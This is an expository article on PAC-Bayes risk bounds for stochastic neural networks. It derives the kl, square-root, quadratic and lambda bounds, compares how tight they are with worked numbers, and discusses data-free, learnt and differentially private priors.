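# Tight PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks: the quadratic objective and its successors

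## What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees for a network with random weights

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the error rate of a predictor whose predictions are partly random. It can be computed from labelled data and holds with a probability chosen beforehand. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the probability distributions over predictors that appear in the bound. The first PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s, but they were not useful for large neural networks until Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained informative limits for networks with far more parameters than training examples. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, derived a "quadratic" form of the bound that is tighter when errors are small. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and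 colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, then used it to train deep networks, and on handwritten digits the guaranteed limits came close to the measured test error.

Suppose someone trains a network on 55,000 labelled images of digits, and it makes almost no mistakes on them. She wants to know what error rate she can guarantee on new images of the same kind, but she can't rely on the training error alone, because the network may have memorised its examples.

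### Why counting parameters does not work

Suppose someone fixes a single predictor before seeing any data, then measures its error rate on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, except with probability at most δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). Training violates the assumption that the predictor is fixed in advance, because it uses the data to choose the predictor. The classical fix is to require the inequality to hold for every candidate at once, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ) when there are M candidates.

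This works well for small M. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 data points, where the best classifier has an error of 0.26 on the data. With 95% confidence, its true error is below 0.322. The tutorial's other example is a small network with 100 hidden units, input images of 10,000 pixels, and weights that can only be +1 or −1. There are 2<sup>1,000,100</sup> such networks, and with 10,000 training images and no training errors, the formula limits the error rate to about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, but the conclusion is the same). This limit is vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1. A million images would lower it to 0.59, which is still worse than tossing a coin.

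When weights vary continuously, M is infinite, so theorists instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. The gap between true and measured error is then of order √(VC dimension/n) (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023, *Generalization Bounds*). For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy point out that on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous, because 72 units connected to 784 pixels have 56,448 weights and there are only 55,000 training images. For the networks they trained, the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

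*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks have this capacity in practice. When the labels of the training images were replaced with random ones and the training procedure was left unchanged, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the error on new images rose to 90%, the level of guessing, as the labels became fully random. The same architecture and training procedure can therefore produce a network that generalises or one that does not. A guarantee that treats all reachable weights alike has to allow for the one that does not, so a useful bound has to depend on the weights that training reached. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents it as a puzzle that the learning algorithm generalises well without a simple class of models.

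### Risk, random weights and two divergences

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training has moved a distribution over weights from one fixed in advance, rather than on the number of possible networks.

The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the training data. Under the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of error. For example, a digit classifier that mislabels 2% of new digits has a risk of 0.02.

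A stochastic network (also called a "probabilistic network" in some papers) draws new weights from a learnt distribution for each prediction, so two passes over the same image of a digit may return a 4 and then a 9. Its risk, R, is the expected loss over both the random weights and a fresh example. Its empirical risk, p, is the average loss on the examples used to evaluate the bound, again averaged over the weights. If the network uses each of two weight vectors half the time, and these make 10 and 30 errors on 1,000 examples, then p is 0.02.

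Training produces a distribution over the network's weights, called the posterior, Q. The prior, P, is a distribution over the same weights, fixed without looking at the examples used to evaluate the bound. In work on deep networks, both are usually Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. For instance, the prior might centre each weight on its random starting value with a standard deviation of 0.1, while training sets the posterior's means and standard deviations.

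The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. It is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of their probability under Q divided by their probability under P. If the prior is spread evenly over eight networks, a posterior that puts all its probability on one of them has a KL of log 8, or about 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A posterior split evenly between two of them has a KL of log 4, or about 1.39 nats. The log M term in the classical bound is the extreme case, where the prior is spread evenly over M candidates and the posterior puts all its probability on one.

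For a single weight with prior mean m₀ and standard deviation σ, and posterior mean m and standard deviation s, the formula is

KL = ½ [ (m − m₀)²/σ² + s²/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/s²) ].

Let the prior have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and let training move the mean to 0.1 and narrow the deviation to 0.05. The bracket is then 1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386, and the KL is 0.82 nats. The shift of the mean accounts for 0.5 of that and the narrowing for the remaining 0.32. When the weights are independent of each other, their KLs add up. A million weights that all changed this way would have a total KL of about 818,000 nats, far too large for a useful bound with a data set of MNIST's size. Posteriors that give useful bounds stay much closer to the prior. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks had about 471,000 parameters and a total KL of 5,144 nats, or roughly a hundredth of a nat per weight. A weight's KL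 can be that small only if the weight tolerates noise nearly as wide as the prior's, which is why Dziugaite and Roy connect their bounds with "flat minima", regions of weight space where the loss hardly changes.

Binary kl, in lower case, is the same divergence between two coin flips, here one that comes up "error" with probability p and one that does so with probability R:

kl(p‖R) = p log(p/R) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − R)).

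The binary kl measures the gap between empirical risk and risk, but its value can differ for gaps of the same size. It is 0.0002 between 0.50 and 0.51, and 0.0019, nearly ten times as much, between 0.02 and 0.03. A gap of one percentage point is far less likely to arise by chance when errors are rare, and the quadratic bound gets its advantage from this.

### The bound and its conditions

With these definitions the PAC-Bayes-kl bound fits on one line. Except with probability δ over the draw of the n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

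kl(p‖R) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

K is the complexity term. The upper bound on the risk is the largest R that satisfies the inequality. It is computed numerically, in a step called kl inversion. For example, if n = 60,000, the empirical risk is 0.02, the KL is 600 nats and δ = 0.05, then the logarithm is 9.2, K is 0.0102, and the bound is 4.68%.

The bound holds under three conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, as the 0-1 loss does. Cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training, can fall outside that range and has to be modified. The prior must not depend on the n examples used in the bound.

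Without the condition on the prior, a researcher could set the prior equal to the posterior after seeing the examples. The KL would then be zero and K would shrink to 0.00015, so the formula would falsely guarantee a tiny error rate even for a network that had memorised random labels. A prior may still depend on other data or on random numbers. Rivasplata and colleagues centre theirs on the network's random initial weights, which is legitimate because those weights are drawn independently of the examples.

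The bound holds for any architecture and any number of parameters, whether or not the optimiser found a good minimum. These factors affect only the size of the limit, through p and KL.

The failure probability δ is over the random draw of the data set. If a thousand groups each collected their own examples and computed a limit with δ = 0.05, then on average at most 50 of them would end up with a network whose risk exceeds its limit. No group could tell from its own data whether it was one of them. The limit depends on δ only through a logarithm, so requiring much higher confidence raises it very little. In the illustration above, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the limit from 4.68% to 4.69%.

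Alquier credits David McAllester with the first PAC-Bayes bounds, initially for finite or countable sets of predictors and in 1999 for general ones. The 1999 bound limits the difference between risk and empirical risk by a square root. In 2001, John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced that difference with the binary kl. The constants above come from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), which proves the bound for n of at least 8. The earlier version had log(2n/δ) where Maurer's has log(2√n/δ), and divided by n − 1 instead of n. Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular". At n = 10,000, it lowers the failure probability for the same limit from one in a hundred to below one in ten thousand.

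### Why it holds for every posterior at once

The proof is short and shows why one may choose the posterior after looking at the data. In it, p(w) is the empirical risk of a single weight vector w, and R(w) is its risk.

It starts with a change of measure, from the posterior to the prior. For any function h of the weights,

average of h under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(average of exp(h) under P).

Alquier attributes the general version of this inequality to Donsker and Varadhan. When the prior is uniform over M networks and the posterior puts all its mass on one, it reduces to the fact that one term in a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum. Let h(w) = n·kl(p(w)‖R(w)). Because binary kl is convex, the divergence between the averaged risks, kl(p‖R), is at most the average of the divergences. Hence n·kl(p‖R) is at most KL(Q‖P) + log A, where A is the average of exp(n·kl(p(w)‖R(w))) under the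 prior.

The next step is to bound the expected value of A. For a weight vector w fixed before the data are drawn, the number of errors in n examples under the 0-1 loss follows a binomial distribution. Maurer writes the expectation of exp(n·kl(p(w)‖R(w))) as a sum over the possible numbers of errors, and the true risk R(w) cancels from every term. The resulting sum depends only on n and lies between √n and 2√n. For other losses with values between 0 and 1, the expectation is no larger, again by convexity. The proof then needs the prior not to depend on the data, so that the averages over the prior and over data sets can be taken in either order. It follows that the expected value of A is also at most 2√n. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) uses Maurer's constants in a more general theorem, where other functions can replace binary kl to give other PAC-Bayes bounds.

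The last step applies Markov's inequality to A, which is positive and has expected value at most 2√n. A therefore exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, log A is at most log(2√n/δ), and dividing by n gives the bound. Maurer considers the use of Markov's inequality the loosest step of the proof.

A depends only on the sample and the prior, not on the posterior Q, so the proof relies on a single random event. When that event holds, the change of measure gives a valid bound for every Q at once. A researcher can therefore try a thousand posteriors on the same data, or run gradient descent through a continuum of them, and keep the one with the smallest bound, which still holds at the same δ. This makes it possible to train a network by minimising the bound itself, an approach that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trace back to McAllester's 1999 paper.

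This freedom also distinguishes a PAC-Bayes posterior from a Bayesian one. In Bayesian statistics, the prior expresses a belief about the weights, and the posterior follows from the prior and the likelihood of the data by Bayes' rule. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior is a reference point and the posterior can be any distribution. A badly chosen prior makes the bound large, but the bound still holds. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that it makes no sense to ask whether a PAC-Bayes posterior approximates the "true" one, because no true one exists. In the special case where the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the posterior that is optimal for the bound coincides with the Bayesian posterior.

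### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound limits the average risk over weight vectors drawn from the posterior, but most people who use a neural network use one fixed vector, whose risk can be very different. If a posterior drew perfect weights 96% of the time and always-wrong weights the other 4%, its risk would be 0.04, but a user who drew once and kept the result might be stuck with the useless network. Real posteriors are nowhere near so lopsided, but the bound doesn't rule that out. The bound also doesn't apply to the network whose weights are the posterior's mean, even though that network often performs better in tests. Dziugaite and Roy say that their results concern the stochastic network and that they would like tighter control over the mean network. Guarantees for a single draw exist, but Hellström and colleagues point out that they apply to one particular posterior and so lack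 the uniformity described above.

The risk is also an average over examples, so a network with a risk of 4% can still fail on every input of some rare kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than 4% of the data.

The limit applies only to new data drawn from the distribution that produced the examples in the bound. If the digits come from a different scanner, or from writers in a country where people cross their sevens, the limit no longer applies, however small δ was. The examples must also be independent, and this can fail even when the distribution stays the same. If a data set contains many near-copies of the same image, for example, it has fewer than n independent examples' worth of evidence, and the computed limit is too low.

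## The quadratic bound and how it improves on the square-root bound

Bisection can find the limit in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, because kl(p‖R) increases as R increases from p. Training is harder because gradient descent requires the derivative of the limit with respect to the weights, and binary kl has no known closed-form inverse. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, add that the limit is not convex in the posterior, which makes it harder to minimise.

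The usual workaround is to replace binary kl with a simpler lower bound and then solve for R. This gives a somewhat larger upper bound on R than exact inversion would, but it holds with the same δ because the lower bound on binary kl always holds. The square-root, quadratic and lambda bounds are all derived this way, and the closer the lower bound is to binary kl, the tighter the resulting bound on R.

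### Pinsker's inequality and its refinement

The square-root bound uses Pinsker's inequality, which for two coin flips is

kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)².

The quadratic bound uses a refined version, valid when q is larger than p:

kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q).

Both follow from one short calculation. Hold p fixed and let the second argument, t, run from p up to q. The slope of kl(p‖t) is (t − p)/(t(1 − t)), and kl(p‖p) is zero, so

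kl(p‖q) = ∫ (t − p)/(t(1 − t)) dt, taken from p to q.

The quantity t(1 − t) in the denominator is the variance of a coin flip that comes up "error" with probability t. It is at most 1/4, its value for a fair coin, so replacing it with 1/4 can only shrink the integral, which then equals 2(q − p)². This proves Pinsker's inequality. For the refined version, t(1 − t) is at most t, which is at most q, so replacing the denominator with q gives the lower bound (q − p)²/(2q).

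Pinsker's inequality therefore uses the variance of a fair coin, 0.25, whatever the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the true variance is 0.0475, and the refined inequality uses 0.05. For example, kl(0.02‖0.05) is 0.0121. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.0018, while the refined inequality gives 0.0090.

The name "refined Pinsker's inequality" is used for two different results. Thiemann and colleagues trace the version above to work by Marton and Samson between 1996 and 2000. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the name for a result of Ordentlich and Weinberger, in which the factor in front of (q − p)² is log((1 − q)/q)/(1 − 2q). *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) reserves "refined" for Ordentlich and Weinberger's result and calls the (q − p)²/(2q) form "localized". At q = 0.05, the factor is 2 in Pinsker's inequality, about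 3.3 in Ordentlich and Weinberger's, and 10 in the version above.

### Deriving the two bounds

The square-root bound takes one line. Pinsker's inequality and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound together give 2(R − p)² ≤ K, and therefore

R ≤ p + √(K/2).

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the same step, applied to a single predictor fixed in advance, gives exactly Hoeffding's inequality. The square-root bound is thus the PAC-Bayes counterpart of Hoeffding's inequality, with the KL term accounting for the choice of posterior after seeing the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call it the "classic" bound because it has the same form as McAllester's 1999 bound.

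With the refined inequality, the same substitution gives (R − p)²/(2R) ≤ K. (If R is no larger than p there is nothing to prove.) Multiplying by 2R and taking square roots leads to

R − p ≤ √(2RK).

Thiemann and colleagues credit this form to a 2003 paper by McAllester. It is of no direct use as a limit, because the unknown risk R appears on both sides. Rivasplata and colleagues removed it from the right-hand side by treating the inequality as a quadratic in the square root of the risk. Write x for √R. Then

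x² − √(2K)·x − p ≤ 0.

The left side is a parabola in x that opens upwards, so x can't exceed the larger root:

x ≤ ½[√(2K) + √(2K + 4p)] = √(K/2) + √(p + K/2).

Squaring both sides gives the quadratic bound,

R ≤ (√(p + K/2) + √(K/2))²,

and multiplying out the square gives a form that is easier to read:

R ≤ p + K + √(2pK + K²).

The quadratic bound is widely used because of a 2021 paper by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which compared it with the square-root and lambda bounds as training objectives. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) uses it as the baseline to improve on.

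The quadratic bound was a modest mathematical step, since Tolstikhin and Seldin had already published an explicit bound of the same type, p + 2K + √(2pK), in 2013. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) note that this older bound follows from the quadratic one, because the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. At p = 0.02 and K = 0.01, the older bound gives 0.060 and the quadratic bound 0.052. The quadratic bound improves much more on the square-root bound, which Dziugaite and Roy had in effect used for training.

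### How much smaller the limit becomes

Take first a stochastic network that makes no errors on the n examples, so that p is zero. The square-root bound is then √(K/2) and the quadratic bound is 2K. For small K these are very different. With 60,000 examples and a KL of 600 nats, as in the earlier illustration, the square-root bound is 7.1% and the quadratic bound 2.0%. With ten times as many examples and the same KL, the square-root bound falls to 2.3% and the quadratic bound to 0.2%. The first shrinks roughly like 1/√n and the second roughly like 1/n, which the textbook calls a "fast convergence rate". (The KL need not stay the same as n grows, since a larger data set lets training move further from the prior at the same K.)

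When p is above zero, the square root in the expanded form brings back a slower term. If K is much smaller than p, the gap between the quadratic bound and the empirical risk is close to √(2pK), which is of order √K again. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call the bound "mixed-rate" for this reason. This gap is 2√p times the square-root bound's gap of √(K/2). With enough data, the quadratic bound's gap is therefore about 0.28 times as wide at an empirical risk of 2%, but it has no advantage at 25%, where the factor is 1.

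These are the values for a few combinations, with the exact limit from kl inversion in the last column:

| Empirical risk p | K | Square-root bound | Quadratic bound | kl inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.148 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.298 | 0.318 | 0.272 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.458 | 0.530 | 0.455 |

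The second row is typical of a good digit classifier. The square-root bound is nearly twice the exact limit there, while the quadratic bound is within about 13% of it. In the last row the square-root bound is tighter. It is almost exact at 0.458, because Pinsker's inequality treats every coin as fair, and coins with error rates between 0.30 and 0.46 are close to fair. The quadratic bound gives 0.530 because it uses 0.53 in place of the variance, which is at most 0.25 for any coin.

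The first row shows that the quadratic bound is loose even where errors are rare. When p is zero, kl(0‖R) equals −log(1 − R), so the exact limit is 1 − e<sup>−K</sup>, just under K, while the quadratic bound gives 2K. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that this factor of 2 is an artefact of the relaxation, and later closed forms remove it.

### The lambda bound

The inequality R − p ≤ √(2RK) can also be made explicit without solving a quadratic. For positive a, b and λ,

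√(ab) ≤ ½(λa + b/λ),

because the right side minus the left is half the square of √(λa) − √(b/λ). Setting a = R and b = 2K gives

R − p ≤ λR/2 + K/λ.

The risk now appears only to the first power. Collecting it on the left and dividing by 1 − λ/2, which is positive as long as λ is below 2, gives the lambda bound:

R ≤ p/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

Thiemann and colleagues published it three years before the quadratic bound, for a different purpose. They wanted to set the balance between fitting the data and staying close to the prior without cross-validation, the standard practice of retraining a model many times on different parts of the data. Their predictors were weighted collections of support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), each trained on a small subsample. These collections predicted about as well as a single support vector machine tuned by cross-validation.

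The parameter λ sets that balance. The bound holds simultaneously for every λ between 0 and 2, since each case follows by algebra from the same PAC-Bayes-kl inequality. A researcher can therefore try many values after seeing the data and keep the best without lowering the confidence level. Catoni's 2007 bound, by contrast, requires the parameter to be fixed before seeing the data. A poor choice of λ can make the bound much looser. At p = 0.02 and K = 0.01, the bound is 0.126 for λ = 0.1, 0.053 for λ = 0.5, 0.060 for λ = 1 and 0.505 for λ = 1.9.

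The best choice, which Thiemann and colleagues give in closed form, is

λ = 2/(√(2p/K + 1) + 1).

In the example this is 0.618, and the bound is then 0.052, the same as the quadratic bound. The agreement is exact for every p and K. To see this, write s for √(2p/K + 1), so that p = K(s² − 1)/2 and the best λ is 2/(s + 1). Then 1 − λ/2 = s/(s + 1), and the two terms of the lambda bound become

p/(1 − λ/2) = K(s − 1)(s + 1)²/(2s) and K/(λ(1 − λ/2)) = K(s + 1)²/(2s).

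They add up to K(s + 1)²/2. Factoring K/2 out of the square in the quadratic bound gives (K/2)(√(2p/K + 1) + 1)², which is the same value because s = √(2p/K + 1).

No other λ gives a tighter bound. Let B be the value of the quadratic bound, which by construction satisfies B − p = √(2BK). For every λ, the lambda bound is an upper limit on all R that satisfy R − p ≤ √(2RK). Since B is one such R, the lambda bound is at least B.

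With the best value of λ, the 2016 lambda bound is the same as the quadratic bound, so the quadratic bound never gives a smaller limit. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues nevertheless list the lambda bound as "fast-rate" and the quadratic bound as "mixed-rate". The advantage of Rivasplata and colleagues' quadratic formula is that it has no parameter to tune.

### The same minimum, reached differently

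Because the bounds coincide, minimising the lambda bound over both the posterior and λ gives the same minimum and the same posterior as minimising the quadratic bound over the posterior alone. Any difference between networks trained with the two bounds has to come from the optimisation.

For a fixed λ, the lambda bound is a weighted sum of the empirical risk and the KL, so it is convex in the posterior. The posterior that minimises it is a Gibbs distribution, in which each predictor's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−λn × its empirical risk). Under the 0-1 loss, n times the empirical risk is the number of errors. If two predictors have equal prior probability and make 2 and 10 errors, then with λ = 0.5 the first is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the second under the posterior. Thiemann and colleagues alternate between computing this posterior and resetting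 λ to its best value, and the bound never rises. However, the bound is not convex in the posterior and λ jointly, so the procedure could in principle stop at a local minimum. The paper gives conditions that rule this out, and in all its experiments the bound had a single minimum even when those conditions failed.

A neural network with Gaussian weights has too many possible weight vectors for the explicit step, and restricting the posterior to Gaussians can also break the convexity. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead start λ at 1 and alternate gradient steps on the posterior and on λ. The quadratic bound has no λ to optimize. Its derivatives with respect to p and K equal those of the lambda bound at the best λ, so each gradient step effectively uses the best λ for the current network.

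This matters because 1/λ is the weight on K relative to empirical risk during training, so lowering K by one unit offsets an increase of 1/λ in empirical risk. At p = 0.02 and K = 0.01, the quadratic bound gives a weight of 1.62. A lambda run in which λ is still at its starting value of 1 gives a weight of 1, which is too low. Since the best λ is never above 1, a λ that lags behind always makes the weight too low and lets the posterior drift further from the prior. In the 2021 experiments, networks trained with the lambda bound generally had a larger KL, a lower test error and a larger certificate than those trained with the quadratic bound. A lagging λ would produce that pattern, but so could the separate hyperparameter searches for each objective, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

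Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compute the final certificate by kl inversion whichever objective they train with, but a tighter relaxation still helps because it penalizes K less during training. At the same p and K, the square-root bound rises at a rate of 3.54 per unit of K, compared with 1.62 for the quadratic bound and 1.15 for the exact limit. Training on the square-root bound therefore keeps the posterior too close to the prior and gives up accuracy gains that would have outweighed the added K in the certificate. The quadratic bound has the same problem to a much smaller degree.

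### Where the two bounds cross

The quadratic bound is smaller than the square-root bound exactly when its own value is below 1/4. The quadratic bound B is the value of R at which the refined inequality becomes an equality, (B − p)²/(2B) = K. If B is below 1/4, then 2 is less than 1/(2B), so 2(B − p)² is less than K. Pinsker's inequality therefore still allows values of R above B, so the square-root bound is larger. The comparison reverses if B is above 1/4, and the two bounds are equal if B is exactly 1/4.

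It follows that both bounds always lie on the same side of 1/4, so computing either one is enough to know which is smaller. The crossover is at K = 2(1/4 − p)². With an empirical risk of zero, the quadratic bound is smaller for any K below 0.125. That threshold falls to 0.045 at an empirical risk of 10% and to 0.005 at 20%. At 25% or above, the square-root bound is always smaller.

Papers often state the condition in terms of the true risk instead. García-Pérez and colleagues write that the quadratic bound is tighter "when and only when" the true risk is below 1/4. The "only when" part is correct whenever the guarantee holds, since a bound below 1/4 then implies a true risk below 1/4. But a true risk below 1/4 does not ensure that the quadratic bound is tighter. In the fourth row of the table, a network with a true risk of 0.15, an empirical risk of 0.14 and K = 0.05 has a square-root bound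 of 0.298 and a quadratic bound of 0.318. The looser wording probably comes from the intermediate inequality R − p ≤ √(2RK), whose right-hand side is smaller than √(K/2) exactly when R is below 1/4. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues make the comparison at that point, before they solve for R. The exact condition is also more practical, because it depends on the bound, which can be computed, rather than on the unknown true risk.

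In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, training with the square-root bound sometimes gave slightly smaller certificates than training with the quadratic bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that this is because the square-root bound is tighter when the true loss is above 0.25. That can't be the explanation, because the quadratic bound was tighter for the loss that the networks were minimising. That loss was a rescaled cross-entropy, not the error rate. In the runs with these two objectives, it averaged less than 0.1 on test images, and the quadratic bound on it was also well below 0.25.

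## Choosing the prior

For a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, the KL divergence usually makes up most of K, because every weight that training moves away from the prior adds to the divergence. Besides using a tighter inequality, which gives a smaller bound for the same K, one can reduce K by choosing a better prior.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST with the quadratic bound. When they centred the prior on random weights, the KL was about 8,300 nats and the certificate was 31.6%. Centring it on weights trained on half of the data reduced the KL to about 30 nats and the certificate to 2.8%. With 60,000 examples, 8,300 nats give a K of 0.138, so even a stochastic network with no training errors could not have a certificate below 13%.

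### Random initial weights as the centre

A data-free prior centers a Gaussian on each weight's random starting value. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw these values from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(number of inputs to the layer), cut off at two standard deviations. For the first layer of an MNIST network, which has 784 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.036. The starting values don't depend on the examples, so the prior is valid.

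The prior is better centred on the initial weights than on zero, because training starts from them. Suppose a weight starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.08, and the prior's standard deviation is 0.03. The distance between the final weight and the prior's mean adds 0.06 nats to the KL divergence if the prior is centred on the starting value, and 3.6 nats if it is centred on zero.

The prior's standard deviation σ is harder to choose. If the prior is narrow, each weight's shift during training adds a lot to the KL. Widening the prior reduces that contribution, but the posterior then has to become much narrower than the prior, which also adds to the KL. For example, by the KL formula for a single Gaussian weight, a weight that training moves by 0.05 and that tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 adds 3.1 nats for σ = 0.02, 1.25 nats for σ = 0.1, and 0.99 nats for the best value, σ = 0.054.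 In general, the best σ² for a given posterior is the average, over all weights, of the squared shift plus the posterior variance. Nobody knows that average before training, so researchers try several values of σ and keep the one with the smallest certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven, from 0.005 to 0.1, and found that large values made training unstable while small ones kept it from exploring. García-Pérez and colleagues searched between 0.02 and 0.08.

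Picking the scale by its certificate makes the prior depend on the data, which the theorem does not allow. A union bound fixes this by applying the theorem to each of C candidate priors with a failure probability of δ/C. The probability that any of the C statements fails is then at most δ, so the researcher can use whichever prior gives the smallest certificate. The logarithm in K becomes log(2√n·C/δ), which increases K by (log C)/n, or about 0.00003 for seven scales and 60,000 examples.

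Only settings that change the prior count towards C. The theorem already covers every posterior, so trying many learning rates for the posterior does not loosen the bound. For learnt priors, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a grid of seven scales, three learning rates, two momentum values and five dropout rates, which gives 210 possible priors. With 30,000 examples in the bound, correcting for these choices adds 0.00018 to K. At an empirical risk of 2% and a K of 0.001, the limit rises from 2.69% to 2.76%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues omit this correction from their certificate formula, and argue in a footnote that even 42 million combinations would add less than 0.0006 to the bound. That amount is actually added to K, and in this example it would raise the limit to 2.89%, which is still a small change.

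The list of priors can be infinite. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, a 2022 survey, describes this method for any countable set of priors. Prior number i gets a share pᵢ of the failure probability, with the shares adding up to 1, and using that prior increases K by log(1/pᵢ)/n. Researchers have used this method to let the data choose the variance of a Gaussian prior.

### Training the centre on part of the data

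With a data-free prior, the KL term can hold the posterior so close to the random weights that the network learns almost nothing. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, compared priors on six data sets. On Har, a data set of human activity recordings in six classes, the stochastic network with a data-free prior had a test error of 76%. When they trained the prior's centre on a tenth of the training data, the test error was 6% and the certificate 7%.

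To build a learnt prior, one sets aside n₀ of the n examples, trains an ordinary network on them, and uses its weights as the prior's means. One then initialises the posterior at this prior and trains it on all n examples. The certificate uses the empirical risk on only the other n − n₀ examples, with n − n₀ as the divisor in K.

The certificate is valid even though the posterior is trained on all n examples, because the theorem requires only the prior to be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound. Once the prior has been trained on n₀ examples, it is fixed, and the remaining n − n₀ examples are an independent sample. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound on those remaining examples therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, simultaneously for all posteriors, including those that depend on all n examples. This is true whatever the n₀ examples were, so the overall failure probability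 is also at most δ. The argument would fail if the loss were averaged over all n examples or the KL were divided by n.

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed this split in 2007. Parrado-Hernández, Shawe-Taylor and others developed it in a 2012 paper on data-dependent priors for kernel methods such as support vector machines. Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor also co-wrote the 2025 paper with García-Pérez, which sets learnt priors aside because on CIFAR-10 they amount to a train-test split.

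Using half of the data for the prior doubles KL/n if the KL stays the same, so the split helps only if the KL falls by more than half. If 90% of the data goes to the prior, the KL has to fall by more than a factor of ten. In the MNIST example it fell by a factor of more than 250, but the gain isn't always that large. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that Ambroladze and co-authors had already found cases where keeping an uninformed prior and using all the data in the bound worked better.

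The prior can also overfit, since ordinary training on the n₀ examples has no KL term to limit it. The certificate stays valid because the errors show up on the remaining examples, but the posterior then either keeps those errors or moves away from the prior and increases the KL. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore used dropout, which switches off random units during training, for the prior. They did not need it for the posterior, which they trained for as many as 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) without overfitting. An undertrained prior did less harm in their MNIST tests. When the prior was trained for only one or two epochs, training the posterior still improved the network a great deal, whereas posteriors that started from random weights did not perform as well.

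As another safeguard in the study of six data sets, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues held back a small part of the prior's examples and kept the version of the prior that did best on them. They still used these examples to train the posterior. They also computed certificates at several stages of the posterior's training and kept the best posterior. Certificates improved on four data sets, for example from 31.8% to 29.1% on Bioresponse, and became slightly worse on two.

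### Training the prior on all the data

*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) avoids the split by training the prior on all n examples and adding a correction for using them twice. They reason that if no single example has much influence on the prior, the prior mostly reflects the distribution behind the data, which the theorem allows it to depend on.

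Differential privacy makes this precise. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. When such an algorithm chooses the prior P, then except with probability δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(p‖R) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

The extra terms come from a result by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors. When a private algorithm chooses the prior from the data, any event that involves the data and the prior is at most e<sup>k</sup> times as probable as it would be if the prior came from a separate, independent data set, plus a small probability β, where k = ε²n/2 + ε√(n·log(2/β)/2). If β = δ/2 and the ordinary theorem is applied with a failure probability of e<sup>−k</sup>δ/2, the total failure probability is at most δ. The logarithm grows by k + log 2, and dividing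 k by n gives the two extra terms.

The correction is acceptable only if ε is small. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 adds 0.0056 to the right-hand side. ε = 1 adds 0.51, which makes the error bound at least 40% even for a network with no training errors.

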